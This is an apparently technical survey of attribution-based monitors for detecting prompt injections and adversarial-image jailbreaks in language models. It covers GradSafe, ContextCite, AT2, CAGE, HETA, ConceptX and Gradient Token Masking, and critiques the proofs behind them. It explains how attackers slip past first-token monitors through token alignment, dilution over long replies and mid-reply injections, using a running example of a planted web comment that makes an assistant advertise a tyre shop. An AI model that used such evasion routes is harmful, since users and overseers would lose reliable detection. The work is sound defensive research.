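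GradSafe also works at the first token but takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters instead of its inputs. It pairs each prompt with the fixed reply "Sure" and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Xie and colleagues first computed these gradients for two harmful and two harmless prompts, and kept the rows and columns of the weight matrices where the harmful prompts' gradients pointed the same way and the harmless ones' did not. GradSafe treats a new prompt as suspicious if its gradients there resemble those of the harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe had an average precision of 0.755, compared with 0.635 for Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned for the task on about 10,000 examples.

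That is impressive for a method that needs four examples, but a gradient over weights doesn't show which words in the prompt mattered, so GradSafe could flag a document without identifying the offending sentence. It also tests whether agreeing to a prompt resembles agreeing to a harmful request, but asking for a summary of the puncture page is harmless, and "Sure" would be a good way to start the response.

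### What has changed since 2024

The models that Qi and colleagues tested are now old, but researchers still find the pattern they described. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that current safety training remains shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to training gradients, which are strong at early positions and decay at later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a model that has started to refuse can already predict the rest of the refusal, so it learns little from the later tokens. On this account, an attacker can also push the model into a harmful continuation partway through its reply, after a first-token monitor has finished its work. One way to do this is to insert text at a random position in the output.

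Some newer training methods also affect tokens later in the reply. Qi and colleagues proposed one that trains on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at each position, and compares its method with standard preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. A model trained this way can still refuse after a compliant opening, so its first token predicts the outcome less reliably.

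The first token may not be the best place to look for signs of harm either. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn at various points in a reply and examines the model's internal state there. The later the marker is placed, the easier it is to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. This signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply, so moving the attribution target to a later word would not recover it.

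ShallowDefend creates a more basic difficulty, because its replies start with the same word whether the model refuses or complies. Ma and colleagues train the model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and only then the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks from 60% to 90%, with a reward that checks only the decision word, although the model also refused more harmless requests. The decision word does control the answer, because when the researchers forced it to be "REFUSE", the reply was safe every time, even before training. But the first word is always "Assessment", so an attribution for the first token would explain why the model followed its template. The same applies to any model that reasons before it answers, or that has to reply in a fixed format such as JSON, where the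 first character is always a bracket.

### Token alignment

In a jailbreak, the attacker usually wants to change how the model's reply starts, but a prompt injection can work without changing it. The comment on the puncture page is an instruction to finish with a recommendation, and the assistant still begins with "The", as it would have without the comment. This is an example of *token alignment*, where the manipulated reply begins with the same token as the reply the model would otherwise have given.

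Zhang and colleagues identify it as the main weakness of first-token attribution, and offer a theorem to explain it. In their setting, the attacker alters an image slightly and a vision-language model reads it together with a text prompt $x$. Write $e^0$ for the embeddings of the clean image, $e$ for those of the altered image, and $\tau$ for the token with which the model would begin its reply to the clean image. The theorem has four assumptions:

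- **B1, high confidence.** On the clean image, the model gives $\tau$ a probability close to 1.
- **B2, token alignment.** The attacker's chosen reply also begins with $\tau$.
- **B3, small perturbation.** The attack moves the embeddings by no more than a small distance $\epsilon$.
- **B4, smoothness.** Near $e^0$, the log-probability of $\tau$ has continuous second derivatives, and the matrix of those derivatives, the *Hessian*, is bounded.

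Theorem 4.2 then states that, for the embedding $e_j$ of any part of the image,

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid x, e) = \nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid x, e^0) + O(\epsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $O(\epsilon)$ stands for a remainder no larger than some constant times $\epsilon$. In words, the first-token gradients are nearly the same on the attacked image as on the clean one.

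The proof has four steps.

1. Write the gradient of the log-probability, as before, as $\tau$'s logit gradient minus the weighted average over all tokens.
2. By B1, nearly all the weight in that average falls on $\tau$, so the two terms almost cancel and the gradient is close to zero.
3. A Taylor expansion around the clean image gives the gradient at $e$ as the gradient at $e^0$, plus the Hessian multiplied by the displacement $e - e^0$, plus smaller terms.
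4. By B3 the displacement is at most $\epsilon$, and by B4 the Hessian is bounded, so everything after the first term is $O(\epsilon)$.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect the model's ordinary preference for starting with $\tau$. Whatever makes the model produce the rest of the attacker's reply appears only in the remainder, which they treat as negligible.

### Problems with the proof

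The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the following objections, which all come from working through their assumptions.

The Taylor argument in steps 3 and 4 makes no use of the fact that $\tau$ is the first token. Take any target $F$ that is smooth near the clean image, with a Hessian whose size is at most $M$. Then

$$\|\nabla F(e) - \nabla F(e^0)\| \le M\epsilon.$$

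$F$ could be the log-probability of the attacker's entire reply, or the length of the model's hidden state. Zhang and colleagues treat the gradient for the entire reply as the correct ranking, which a target that requires less computation should approximate. But by their own argument, that gradient would also be nearly the same on the attacked and clean images, and so equally useless. The argument holds even for a first token that is not aligned, so it can't explain why alignment makes a difference.

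The remainder is negligible only if $M\epsilon$ is small compared with the gradient on the clean image, and the assumptions don't guarantee that. Adversarial images work because a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the output, which suggests that $M$ may be very large. B3 is also doubtful, because it limits the movement of the embeddings while the attacker's limit applies to the pixels, and the image encoder may magnify a small change in the pixels into a large change in the embeddings. Some of the attacks in the paper's experiments had no limit on the pixels.

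Step 2 concerns something else, *saturation*, the shrinking of gradients by the factor $1-p$ that came up with the log-odds. The effect is real, but it matters less than it seems. With only two candidate tokens, the log-odds are simply the gap $g$ between their logits, so

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla g.$$

For the same $\nabla g$, the scores at $p = 0.99$ are fifty times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, but their order doesn't change.

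In real models, the first token's probability can be well above 0.99. Chen and colleagues report a Llama 2 example where it was 0.999978 for a harmless prompt and 0.999981 for a jailbreak. The factor $1-p$ is then about 0.00002, which makes the scores over 20,000 times smaller than at 0.5. A monitor that raises an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold would almost never raise one, and rounding errors could also start to change the order of the scores. Using the log-odds as the target removes the factor and solves both problems. Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence is less affected, because it blanks out the highest-scoring 5% of the image's tokens however small the scores are.

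Saturation doesn't rescue the claim about the remainder either. In the two-token case, the Hessian of $\log p$ is

$$(1-p)\left(\nabla^2 g - p\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{T}\right),$$

which contains the same factor $1-p$. As the model becomes more certain, the clean gradient and the correction that the attack adds to it both shrink, and their relative size need not change much.

The paper also doesn't make clear which first-token score its experiments used. It defines the method with the gradient of the probability, proves the theorem for the log-probability, and labels the method "logit" in its results. Probability and log-probability give the same order at a single input. But if the experiments did use logits, step 2 doesn't apply to the tested method, because raw logits don't saturate.

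### The wrong gap

An aligned first token still has the problem that the attacker did not change the gap between it and its rivals. Suppose the assistant is choosing between "The" and "This" to begin its summary of the puncture page. The user's request and the article both favour "The", and the planted comment hardly affects the choice. The table shows an illustrative effect of each part on the logit gap and the resulting scores at two levels of confidence.

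| Part of the input | Effect on the gap | Score at p = 0.5 | Score at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Article | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Planted comment | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The comment ranks last in every column. Removing the saturation factor doesn't change this, because it only turns the last column back into the first. A better attribution method wouldn't help either. Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values should all give the comment a low score, and that score would be correct, because the assistant would have begun with "The" even without the comment.

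The comment's influence appears about forty words later, where the assistant began the link instead of ending its summary. Suppose the link's first token has a probability of 0.9 at that position with the comment and 0.001 without it. A contrastive target there could capture this difference, which is 6.8 in log-probability.

None of this depends on the theorem. B3 doesn't apply, because the comment is a block of inserted text rather than a small perturbation. Alignment requires only that the planted material affects the later tokens without affecting the choice of the first.

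Adversarial images may tend towards the same result even when the attacker isn't trying to hide them. The attacker maximises the summed log-probability of the chosen reply, and a first token with a probability of 0.99 can add only 0.01 to that sum. A later token with a probability of 0.0001 can add up to 9.2. The search therefore works almost entirely on raising the probabilities of later tokens, and the first token has little influence on which parts of the image change. Those parts may still affect the first token, since the same network processes everything. This may be why first-token scores still stopped many of the aligned attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though fewer than the hidden-state norm they recommend instead.

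Alignment is easy for an attacker to arrange. Anyone who can guess how the model would normally begin can start the chosen reply the same way, and someone planting text can ask the model to add something at the end of its reply. Zhang and colleagues cite UltraBreak and JPS, two recent jailbreak methods for vision-language models, as attacks that steer the opening words.

Collections of test attacks may understate the problem. Zhang and colleagues show six sample attacks with the model's replies before and after their defence, and the first word differs in all six. For example, when asked for three multiplication questions, the attacked model begins "Download the guide at malware.com", while the defended model begins with a numbered question. These attacks take over the reply from its first word, but an attacker who wants to advertise a tyre shop without being noticed would do better to leave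 the summary unchanged.

### When the first token is a sound target

When an attack changes the first token, the first-token target can work very well. Such attacks include those that replace the whole reply and jailbreaks that turn "Sorry" into "Sure". In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, blanking out the image regions with the highest first-token scores left 0.91% of non-aligned attacks successful, the same as with the hidden-state norm.

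The first token is also a sound target when it is the whole answer. If a company uses a model to label emails as spam or not spam with a single token, the first-token and sequence targets are the same number, and an injected instruction has to change that token to achieve anything. An injection also has to change the first token of a longer reply that opens with a verdict, such as a review that starts with "Accept" or "Reject", if the attacker wants to change the verdict.

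For open-ended replies, the first token can serve as an early check, as long as the monitor treats only a high score as informative. A high score for a passage that should not affect how the reply begins, such as a comment at the foot of a web page, is a good reason to investigate, but the later checks are still needed after a low score. Designers can measure how useful the early check is by running their test attacks with and without the planted material and counting how often the first token changes. It will probably not change often for an assistant that starts nearly every summary with "The".

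## The case for the whole response

An attacker who leaves the first token unchanged still has to change some later token to achieve anything. The sequence target, the summed log-probability of the reply, includes that token wherever it falls. Using this target to monitor the puncture page doesn't require knowing that the comment changes the end of the summary, or that the attacker wants a link there.

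With leave-one-out, the resulting score is easy to interpret. It is the natural logarithm, measured in *nats*, of how many times more probable a part of the input made the reply. A score of one nat means the part made the reply about 2.7 times more probable, and a score of six nats means about 400 times.

The sequence target also guarantees that any part that changes the probabilities of the possible replies has a positive average score, provided the model samples its replies according to their probabilities. The first-token target lacks this guarantee. The average score is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the replies with the part and the replies without it, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The score for a single reply can still mislead, because a part may raise the probability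 of some tokens and lower that of others, as Palm Coast did with golf and hiking.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs a run of the model for every part of the input, and a Wikipedia article can have hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by removing many parts at once:

1. Split the context, such as a web page, into sentences.
2. Make an altered version that keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, and re-score the original reply on it. Do this for 32 to 256 versions.
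3. Convert each of the reply's probabilities to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its attribution score.

Thirty-two measurements would normally be too few to fit a weight for each of 100 sentences. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and this works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 versions of a 98-sentence context were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered.

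Random removal also helps with redundant passages, which leave-one-out tends to miss. If the puncture page contained the planted comment twice, both copies would be missing from about a quarter of the versions, and the linear model would give each copy roughly half the credit.

For a long reply, the target in step 3 is nearly the same as the sequence target, because the reply's probability is tiny, and log-odds and log-probability are almost equal for tiny probabilities. ContextCite can also explain a chosen statement within the reply, using the probability of that statement given the input and everything the model wrote before it.

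Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two kinds of question answering. With 32 versions, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity on two measures, the top-$k$ drop and the *linear datamodeling score*. The second is the rank correlation between the effects that the scores predict for random removals and the actual effects. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

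ContextCite was also tested on articles with planted prompt injections, and it ranked the injection as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This strongly supports explaining the whole response, although some of the test sets were small. One had 20 handwritten attacks, and another had the 22 attacks that succeeded out of 1,000 attempts to optimise a planted string. One apparent failure may have been a correct attribution. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused to discuss that subject when the planted string was absent.

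### AT2

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every reply. AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pays most of the cost in advance. It predicts the effect of removing a passage from the attention that the reply pays to it. If $a_{h,i}$ is the attention from the reply's tokens to passage $i$ in head $h$, averaged over the reply, the score is

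$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}.$$

The coefficients $\theta_h$ express how useful each head is. To learn them, AT2 makes 32 random removals in each of 2,000 training examples and finds the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the measured changes in log-odds. This takes about 64,000 forward passes and is done once per model. ContextCite would use as many on 2,000 replies, so a busy monitor would soon save computation by using AT2. Scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

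On the same two measures, AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each reply, and better than gradients or average attention. The tests used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which matters for a monitor because nobody has training examples of future attacks. However, none of the six datasets was a collection of attacks, so the results don't show whether the same heads remain informative when an injection controls the response.

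### Dilution

In a sum over the whole reply, weak effects on many tokens can outweigh a strong effect on a few. Suppose an attacker planted 6 of a reply's 40 tokens. The injected text adds 5 nats to the log-probability of the first planted token and 0.2 to each of the other five. The user's request adds 0.3 to each of the 34 ordinary tokens.

| Tokens scored | Injected text | User's request |
|---|---|---|
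| 6 planted tokens | 6.0 | 0 |
| 34 ordinary tokens | 0 | 10.2 |
| Whole reply | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Whole reply, per token | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The injection ranks above the request on the planted tokens alone but below it over the whole reply. Dividing by length doesn't change the ranking, because it divides both scores by the same number. With these figures, the injection ranks first only if the reply has fewer than 20 ordinary tokens, so an attacker benefits when the assistant writes long replies.

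Noise adds to the problem, because removing any sentence slightly changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to it. If those changes were independent and typically 0.3 nats, they would add up to about 1.7 nats over 34 tokens and 5.5 over 340. The second figure is almost as large as the injection's entire effect.

One of ContextCite's failures looks like dilution. The context was an article about a Japanese pool player, with a planted instruction to talk about 10-ball, a variety of pool. Phi-3-mini's answer drew heavily on the article and added an incorrect reference to 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the injection in the top three but not first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute such misses to injections that change the output only subtly.

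Part of the problem disappears if the monitor scores only untrusted material, which excludes the user's request. The monitor then compares the planted comment only with the article, whose influence usually comes from several sentences. If the 10.2 nats came equally from five sentences, each would score about 2 and the comment would rank first with 6.0. This may be one reason ContextCite did so well on injections. But a single article sentence that shaped most of the summary could still outrank the comment.

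### Scoring a suspect span

The more direct remedy is to explain only the part of the reply that looks suspicious. For the planted span in the example, the injection leads 6.0 to 0. But the main attraction of the sequence target was that nobody had to guess where the manipulation was, and choosing a span seems to require that guess again.

Scoring each sentence of the reply separately avoids this. With ContextCite, it takes almost no extra computation, because each re-scoring pass already produces the log-probability of every token. The same 32 passes can be used for every sentence, and only the linear fit has to be repeated. If the sentence containing the link had 6 planted tokens and 6 ordinary ones, the injection would score 6.0 there and the request 1.8. The monitor can then rank each passage by its highest score on any sentence.

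The main faithfulness tests of ContextCite and AT2 used one sentence of the reply as the target at a time, so their results are better evidence for explaining sentences than for explaining whole replies. However, explaining each sentence separately creates more chances for a false alarm. A 10-sentence reply and a 40-sentence page produce 400 scores, and the highest of 400 noisy scores will often be high by chance.

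A monitor could also look for particular content, such as links, telephone numbers, product names or tool calls. This keeps the number of spans small but misses any attack that the monitor's designers didn't anticipate. It could instead look for sudden jumps in the token-level scores, since removing the comment would lower the log-probability of the first planted token by 5 nats and have little effect on most of the others. But a legitimate detail can produce the same pattern. If only one sentence of the article gives the right tyre pressure, removing it will make that number in the summary much less likely. A monitor can use jumps to choose which spans to examine, but it needs another method to judge whether the passage behind them is an instruction.

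There is good evidence that the choice of span matters. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They attributed the answer and the explanation separately, using the summed log-probability of each as the target. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME, a method based on random removals, and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Attributing the answer and explanation together would blend two quite different rankings, and the explanation would probably dominate because it is longer.

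The whole response is still the better target when the manipulation is spread thinly across it. For example, some researchers have hidden requests for positive reviews in their papers. Such a request might add 0.1 nats to each token of a 400-token review by making the tone slightly warmer throughout. The total would be 40 nats, but each 20-token sentence would receive only 2. A monitor should therefore use both the total and the highest sentence score, which come from the same re-scoring passes.

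### Influence that passes through the reply

In the example, the injected text adds 5 nats to the first planted token but only 0.2 to each of the others. One would expect this from re-scoring, because when the monitor removes the comment, the first planted words stay in the generated prefix and help predict the rest.

If the target is the entire planted span, the total is still correct. The tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the span, and the span is about 400 times less likely without the comment. The monitor misses most of the injection's effect only if its span starts too late. Scoring only the last five planted tokens would attribute 1.0 nat to the injection, compared with 6.0 for the full span. Starting each span at the beginning of its sentence prevents many such errors.

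Attributing only the final answer to the model's sources may miss an injection when the model reasons at length before answering. The injection may act early in thousands of tokens of reasoning, and by the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning is enough to predict that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2, an attribution method, to attribute the answers of a Qwen-based reasoning model to its earlier reasoning. An investigator could trace an answer to a sentence of the reasoning, and then trace that sentence to the page that contained the injection.

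Walker and Ewetz's attribution graph, CAGE, automates this. If the six planted tokens depend only on the comment and one another, CAGE gives the comment full credit for all six.

But CAGE makes dilution worse, because its rescaling gives every token of the reply one unit of credit to assign, whether its original effects were large or small. In the example, the 34 ordinary tokens would give the user's request 34 units, and the planted ones would give the comment 6. Before rescaling, the request led by 10.2 to 6.0. CAGE is therefore best suited to explaining a chosen span.

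Walker and Ewetz needed the rescaling because the totals could otherwise explode as influence passed from token to token. They removed negative scores because these could flip signs along the way and cancel real influence. They describe the graph as an abstraction with linear effects, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

One test of CAGE used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit for the final answer. CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. When the underlying method removed single sentences, the share rose from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smallest Llama model. But passing credit along can't correct poor scores from the underlying method, and with Integrated Gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the share fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

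Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, follow influence inside the network instead. For one target token, HETA gives input token $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is a gate that follows attention through the layers and counts only routes that end at the target. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is near zero. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

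The gate can recover some of the influence that passes through the reply. As the model reads the first half of the address, attention can copy information from the comment into the internal vectors at those positions, and that information can then influence the target token. HETA includes these routes. But because it computes all three terms with the reply fixed, it leaves out the comment's role in making the model write the first half of the address. CAGE is designed to capture that role.

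The curvature estimator in Pramanik and colleagues' algorithm would not capture an interaction between the comment and a generated word. They present the curvature term as a way to capture interactions between tokens, but the estimator uses only the part of the Hessian that relates each token to itself.

HETA's default target is the first token of the answer. For a longer span, Pramanik and colleagues use the summed log-probability and add up the scores for each token, without passing credit between tokens. The answers in their own dataset average 2.3 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about long replies.

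There is good evidence that the gate helps for single tokens. Pramanik and colleagues altered the model's internal vectors and compared the effects with the scores. On GPT-J, the correlation was 0.78 with the gate and 0.53 without it. HETA's advantage over other methods depends heavily on the test. On a dataset of long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on a "soft" deletion measure, while no other method exceeded 2.05. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, it scored 0.60 and the next-best method scored 0.59.

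### Waiting for the reply

A monitor that scores the whole reply has to wait until the reply is finished, unlike a first-token monitor. Scoring one sentence at a time shortens the delay. This works because ContextCite's target for a statement depends only on the input and the reply so far. The assistant can show each sentence once the monitor has checked it. When the harm would come from an action, the assistant can show the text immediately and hold back only the tool call.

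The compute required depends more on the method than on the target. The gradient of the summed log-probability still takes a single backward pass, though it uses more memory as the text grows, which is a constraint for long documents. Methods that explain each token separately are much slower. HETA took 455 seconds to explain one token in each of 1,000 examples on GPT-J, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens. At that rate, a 40-token reply would take about 18 seconds, or about 10 with HETA's fastest approximation.

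AT2 shows that gradients and repeated runs aren't always necessary. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Its estimator uses the attention weights between a stretch of the output and each image region to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to that region. The model already computes these weights as it writes, so collecting them adds very little work. However, the estimator learns only from examples where the model reached the correct answer, which may not prepare it well to recognise an attack.

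Using a smaller model for the attribution also saves time. *AttriBoT* (2024), a set of techniques for speeding up leave-one-out, includes this option, but smaller stand-ins gave scores that were less faithful to the original model. Monitors that use an open model because they can't see inside the assistant may have the same problem.

### Scoring the meaning instead of the words

The sequence target explains the exact wording of a reply. If the user asks for a formal tone, removing that request might make every sentence less likely, even if the assistant would still say the same things more casually. Similarly, because the article also mentions the tyre shop, the assistant might still recommend it in different words after the monitor removes the comment. The original wording would become less likely, so the comment would get too much credit for the recommendation.

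Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, explain the meaning of the reply with a method called ConceptX. It keeps a random subset $S$ of the prompt's content words, deletes or replaces the rest, and has the model write a new reply $f(S)$. It then compares the new reply with a target text $t$:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(\mathrm{Emb}(f(S)),\ \mathrm{Emb}(t)\big).$$

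$\mathrm{Emb}$ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine is high when two vectors point the same way. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. The target text can be the original reply, another reference text, or a single word such as "harmful", which the researchers call an *aspect*.

ConceptX has the model write a new reply each time, so it includes influence that passes through earlier generated words, which re-scoring leaves out. But it needs a full reply for every subset of content words, and the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of those words. Amara and colleagues limited their main tests to prompts of fewer than 60 tokens. ConceptX also ignores function words, so it can't attribute any influence to the "not" in a planted instruction not to mention a rival shop.

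To test ConceptX against jailbreaks, Amara and colleagues removed the word it scored highest from each of 1,113 attack prompts and gave the edited prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate fell from 0.463 to 0.242. Removing a random word reduced it to 0.383, more than a third of the same improvement without any attribution. Self-Reminder, a defence that only adds safety instructions to the prompt, did slightly better than ConceptX, at 0.223. The test also differs considerably from finding an injection. Deleting the key noun from a harmful request may make the reply safe simply because the prompt no longer asks for anything harmful.

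An aspect names the behaviour a monitor should look for, but using one as the target gave mixed results. When the aspect was "woman" or "man", ConceptX ranked the gender word in a prompt first nearly twice as often as when the target was the original reply. When the aspect was "harmful", the jailbreak defence got worse. The attack success rate was 0.315, compared with 0.281 for the original reply under the same word-replacement method.

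For the puncture page, similarity to the original reply would suffer from dilution, as with the similarity-based scalarizers. An aspect such as "recommends a shop" would avoid this, but the designers would have to guess what the attacker wanted. Comparing the meaning of individual sentences would not require that guess, but the monitor would have to match the sentences of each new reply to those of the old one.

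## The case for the model's internal state and full prediction

A monitor that uses the sequence target needs a reply to score. The first-token target is available before the model has written anything, but it provides little information about what the model will write later. The hidden-state norm target is meant to combine the advantages of both. It is the length of the model's last internal vector, and the hope is that this vector holds information about the rest of the reply that the first token's probability leaves out. The norm target comes from the study of adversarial images that also supplied the theorem on token alignment, since revised as *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

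### Gradient Token Masking

Zhang and colleagues use the target in a defence called Gradient Token Masking (GTM), which cleans an image before the model replies to it:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a row of embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the image tokens.
2. The model reads them along with the user's text and computes $h_1$, its last internal vector at the position that predicts the first token.
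3. One backward pass gives every image token a score, $s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$.
4. GTM replaces the highest-scoring 5% of the image tokens with zeros.
5. The model writes its reply from the remaining tokens.

The inner norm in step 3 is the target, the length of $h_1$. The outer norm turns the gradient, which has one entry for each number in the embedding, into a single score. A high score means that a small change to the token's embedding could make $h_1$ much longer or much shorter, but it doesn't show which.

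GTM masks 5% of the tokens in every image without determining whether the image is malicious, so a picture with 1,000 tokens loses 50 even if nobody has tampered with it. Zhang and colleagues chose 5% because masking more brought little extra protection and hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The defence adds little delay, raising the average response time from 3.28 seconds to 3.50.

GTM also stops most attacks. In a test with VMA, an attack that optimises an image for one particular prompt, it cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2-VL from 90.5% to zero, and on two other models from over 99% to under 2%. It was less effective against images with an adversarial patch that could appear in different places, where 13.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 48.2% without a defence. It was even less effective against BAP, a jailbreak that alters both the image and the text, and cut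 its success rate only from 30.9% to 20.9%. These results are good evidence for masking a few sensitive tokens, but weaker evidence for using the norm as the target, because first-token scores worked just as well when the attack changed the first token.

### The theorem behind the norm

The argument for the norm is a second theorem. Zhang and colleagues take the gradient of the attacker's whole reply as the ideal score. A monitor can't compute this before the model replies, because it doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to write. The theorem states that the norm gives nearly the same ranking. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the negative log-probability of the attacker's reply, there is a positive constant $C$ such that, for every image token,

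$$\|\nabla_{e_j} \mathcal{L}\|_2 = C\, s_j + O(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the size of the perturbation. The proof adds three assumptions to the four behind the theorem on token alignment:

- **B5, attack success.** The attacker's reply is far more probable on the altered image than on the clean one.
- **B6, local linearity.** Near the altered image, small changes to the embeddings have roughly proportional effects on $h_1$ and on the log-probabilities of the later tokens.
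- **B7, hidden-state alignment.** Write $\Psi_t(h_1)$ for the log-probability of the reply's token $t$ as a function of $h_1$. Then, for some $\lambda > 0$,

$$g = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\partial \Psi_t}{\partial h_1} \approx \lambda h_1.$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which moving $h_1$ changes the later tokens' probabilities fastest. According to B7, $g$ is parallel to $h_1$.

The proof goes as follows, with $J_j$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h_1$ with respect to $e_j$.

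1. Split the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ into a part for the first token and a part for all the later ones.
2. By the theorem on token alignment, the first part is nearly the same as on the clean image. Treat it as a background term $b_j$ that has nothing to do with the attack.
3. Suppose that the image affects the later tokens mainly through $h_1$. By the chain rule, the second part is then $g^{T} J_j$.
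4. The gradient of the norm is $h_1^{T} J_j / \|h_1\|$.
5. By B7, $g^{T} J_j \approx \lambda h_1^{T} J_j$, which is $\lambda \|h_1\|$ times the gradient of the norm. Take lengths, and treat the background as the same for every token.

The conclusion depends mostly on B7, the assumption that $g$ and $h_1$ are parallel. After step 3, the ideal score depends on how far each image token can move $h_1$ along $g$, and the norm score depends on how far it can move $h_1$ along $h_1$ itself. The two rankings agree if these directions are parallel. Zhang and colleagues don't argue for this assumption or measure the angle between $g$ and $h_1$.

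If B7 is false, the norm can rank image regions in the wrong order. Suppose $h_1$ has two entries and equals (10, 0), and that one region can move it by (1, 0.1) and another by (0.1, 1). The norm scores are about 1 and 0.1, but if the direction that matters for the later tokens is (0, 1), the correct scores are 0.1 and 1. In a real model, $h_1$ has thousands of entries, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. For 4,000 entries, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.016, where 1 would mean parallel. Gradients and hidden states aren't random, but some mechanism would still have to align them.

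The sign in B7 is also odd. Because $g$ points towards higher loss, the assumption implies that lengthening $h_1$ makes the rest of the attacker's reply less probable. This doesn't affect the ranking, since the scores ignore signs, but it's hard to see why it would be true of a successful attack.

The proof has some smaller gaps. It bases step 3 on B6, but local linearity doesn't imply that the image's influence passes through $h_1$. It never uses B5. Step 5 also fails in general, because a background that is the same for every token can still change their order by magnitude. If the later-token gradients of two image tokens are 3 and 1 and the background is −3 for both, the totals are 0 and −2, so the weaker token ranks first. This gap is probably harmless when the first token is nearly certain, since the background is then close to zero.

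### Where the later tokens get their information

The objections here and in the next part are not in the paper. They come from comparing its assumptions with how a transformer works.

Through attention, later positions average the value vectors from earlier positions, weighted according to the keys. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before. No layer follows the last one, so attention never passes its output to later positions, and the model uses $h_1$ only to choose the first token.

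This is a serious problem for the theorem. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ holds the attacker's reply fixed, so the first token stays the same however $h_1$ changes. Replacing $h_1$ with zeros just after the model had picked its first token would leave the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The derivative $\partial \Psi_t / \partial h_1$ in B7 is therefore zero when read as a causal effect.

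Later tokens instead get their information about the image by attending to the image tokens at every layer and to the earlier layers' states at the first position. Similarly, when the assistant reaches the end of its summary of the puncture page, it can attend to the planted comment itself, so the vector that predicted "The" doesn't need to contain anything about the tyre shop. A model might plan the link in advance, but later positions could read that plan only from the earlier layers.

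$\Psi_t$ could still exist as a summary of a correlation. The same layers process the same image for every token, so $h_1$ and the later tokens share causes. But $h_1$ is one vector, while the image consists of hundreds or more, so many changes to the image would leave $h_1$ unchanged and still affect the later tokens. The norm gives those changes no weight.

Shared causes may also explain why GTM works as well as it does. An adversarial region that strongly disturbs the early layers will probably have a large gradient for almost any target. A simple control would be to score the image tokens by how far they move $h_1$ in a random direction and mask the top 5%. If that stopped about as many attacks as GTM, the norm would have no special connection with the attacker's reply.

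### Before or after normalisation

Transformers rescale the last hidden state before computing logits from it. The Qwen2 family uses a method called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight $w_i$:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}.$$

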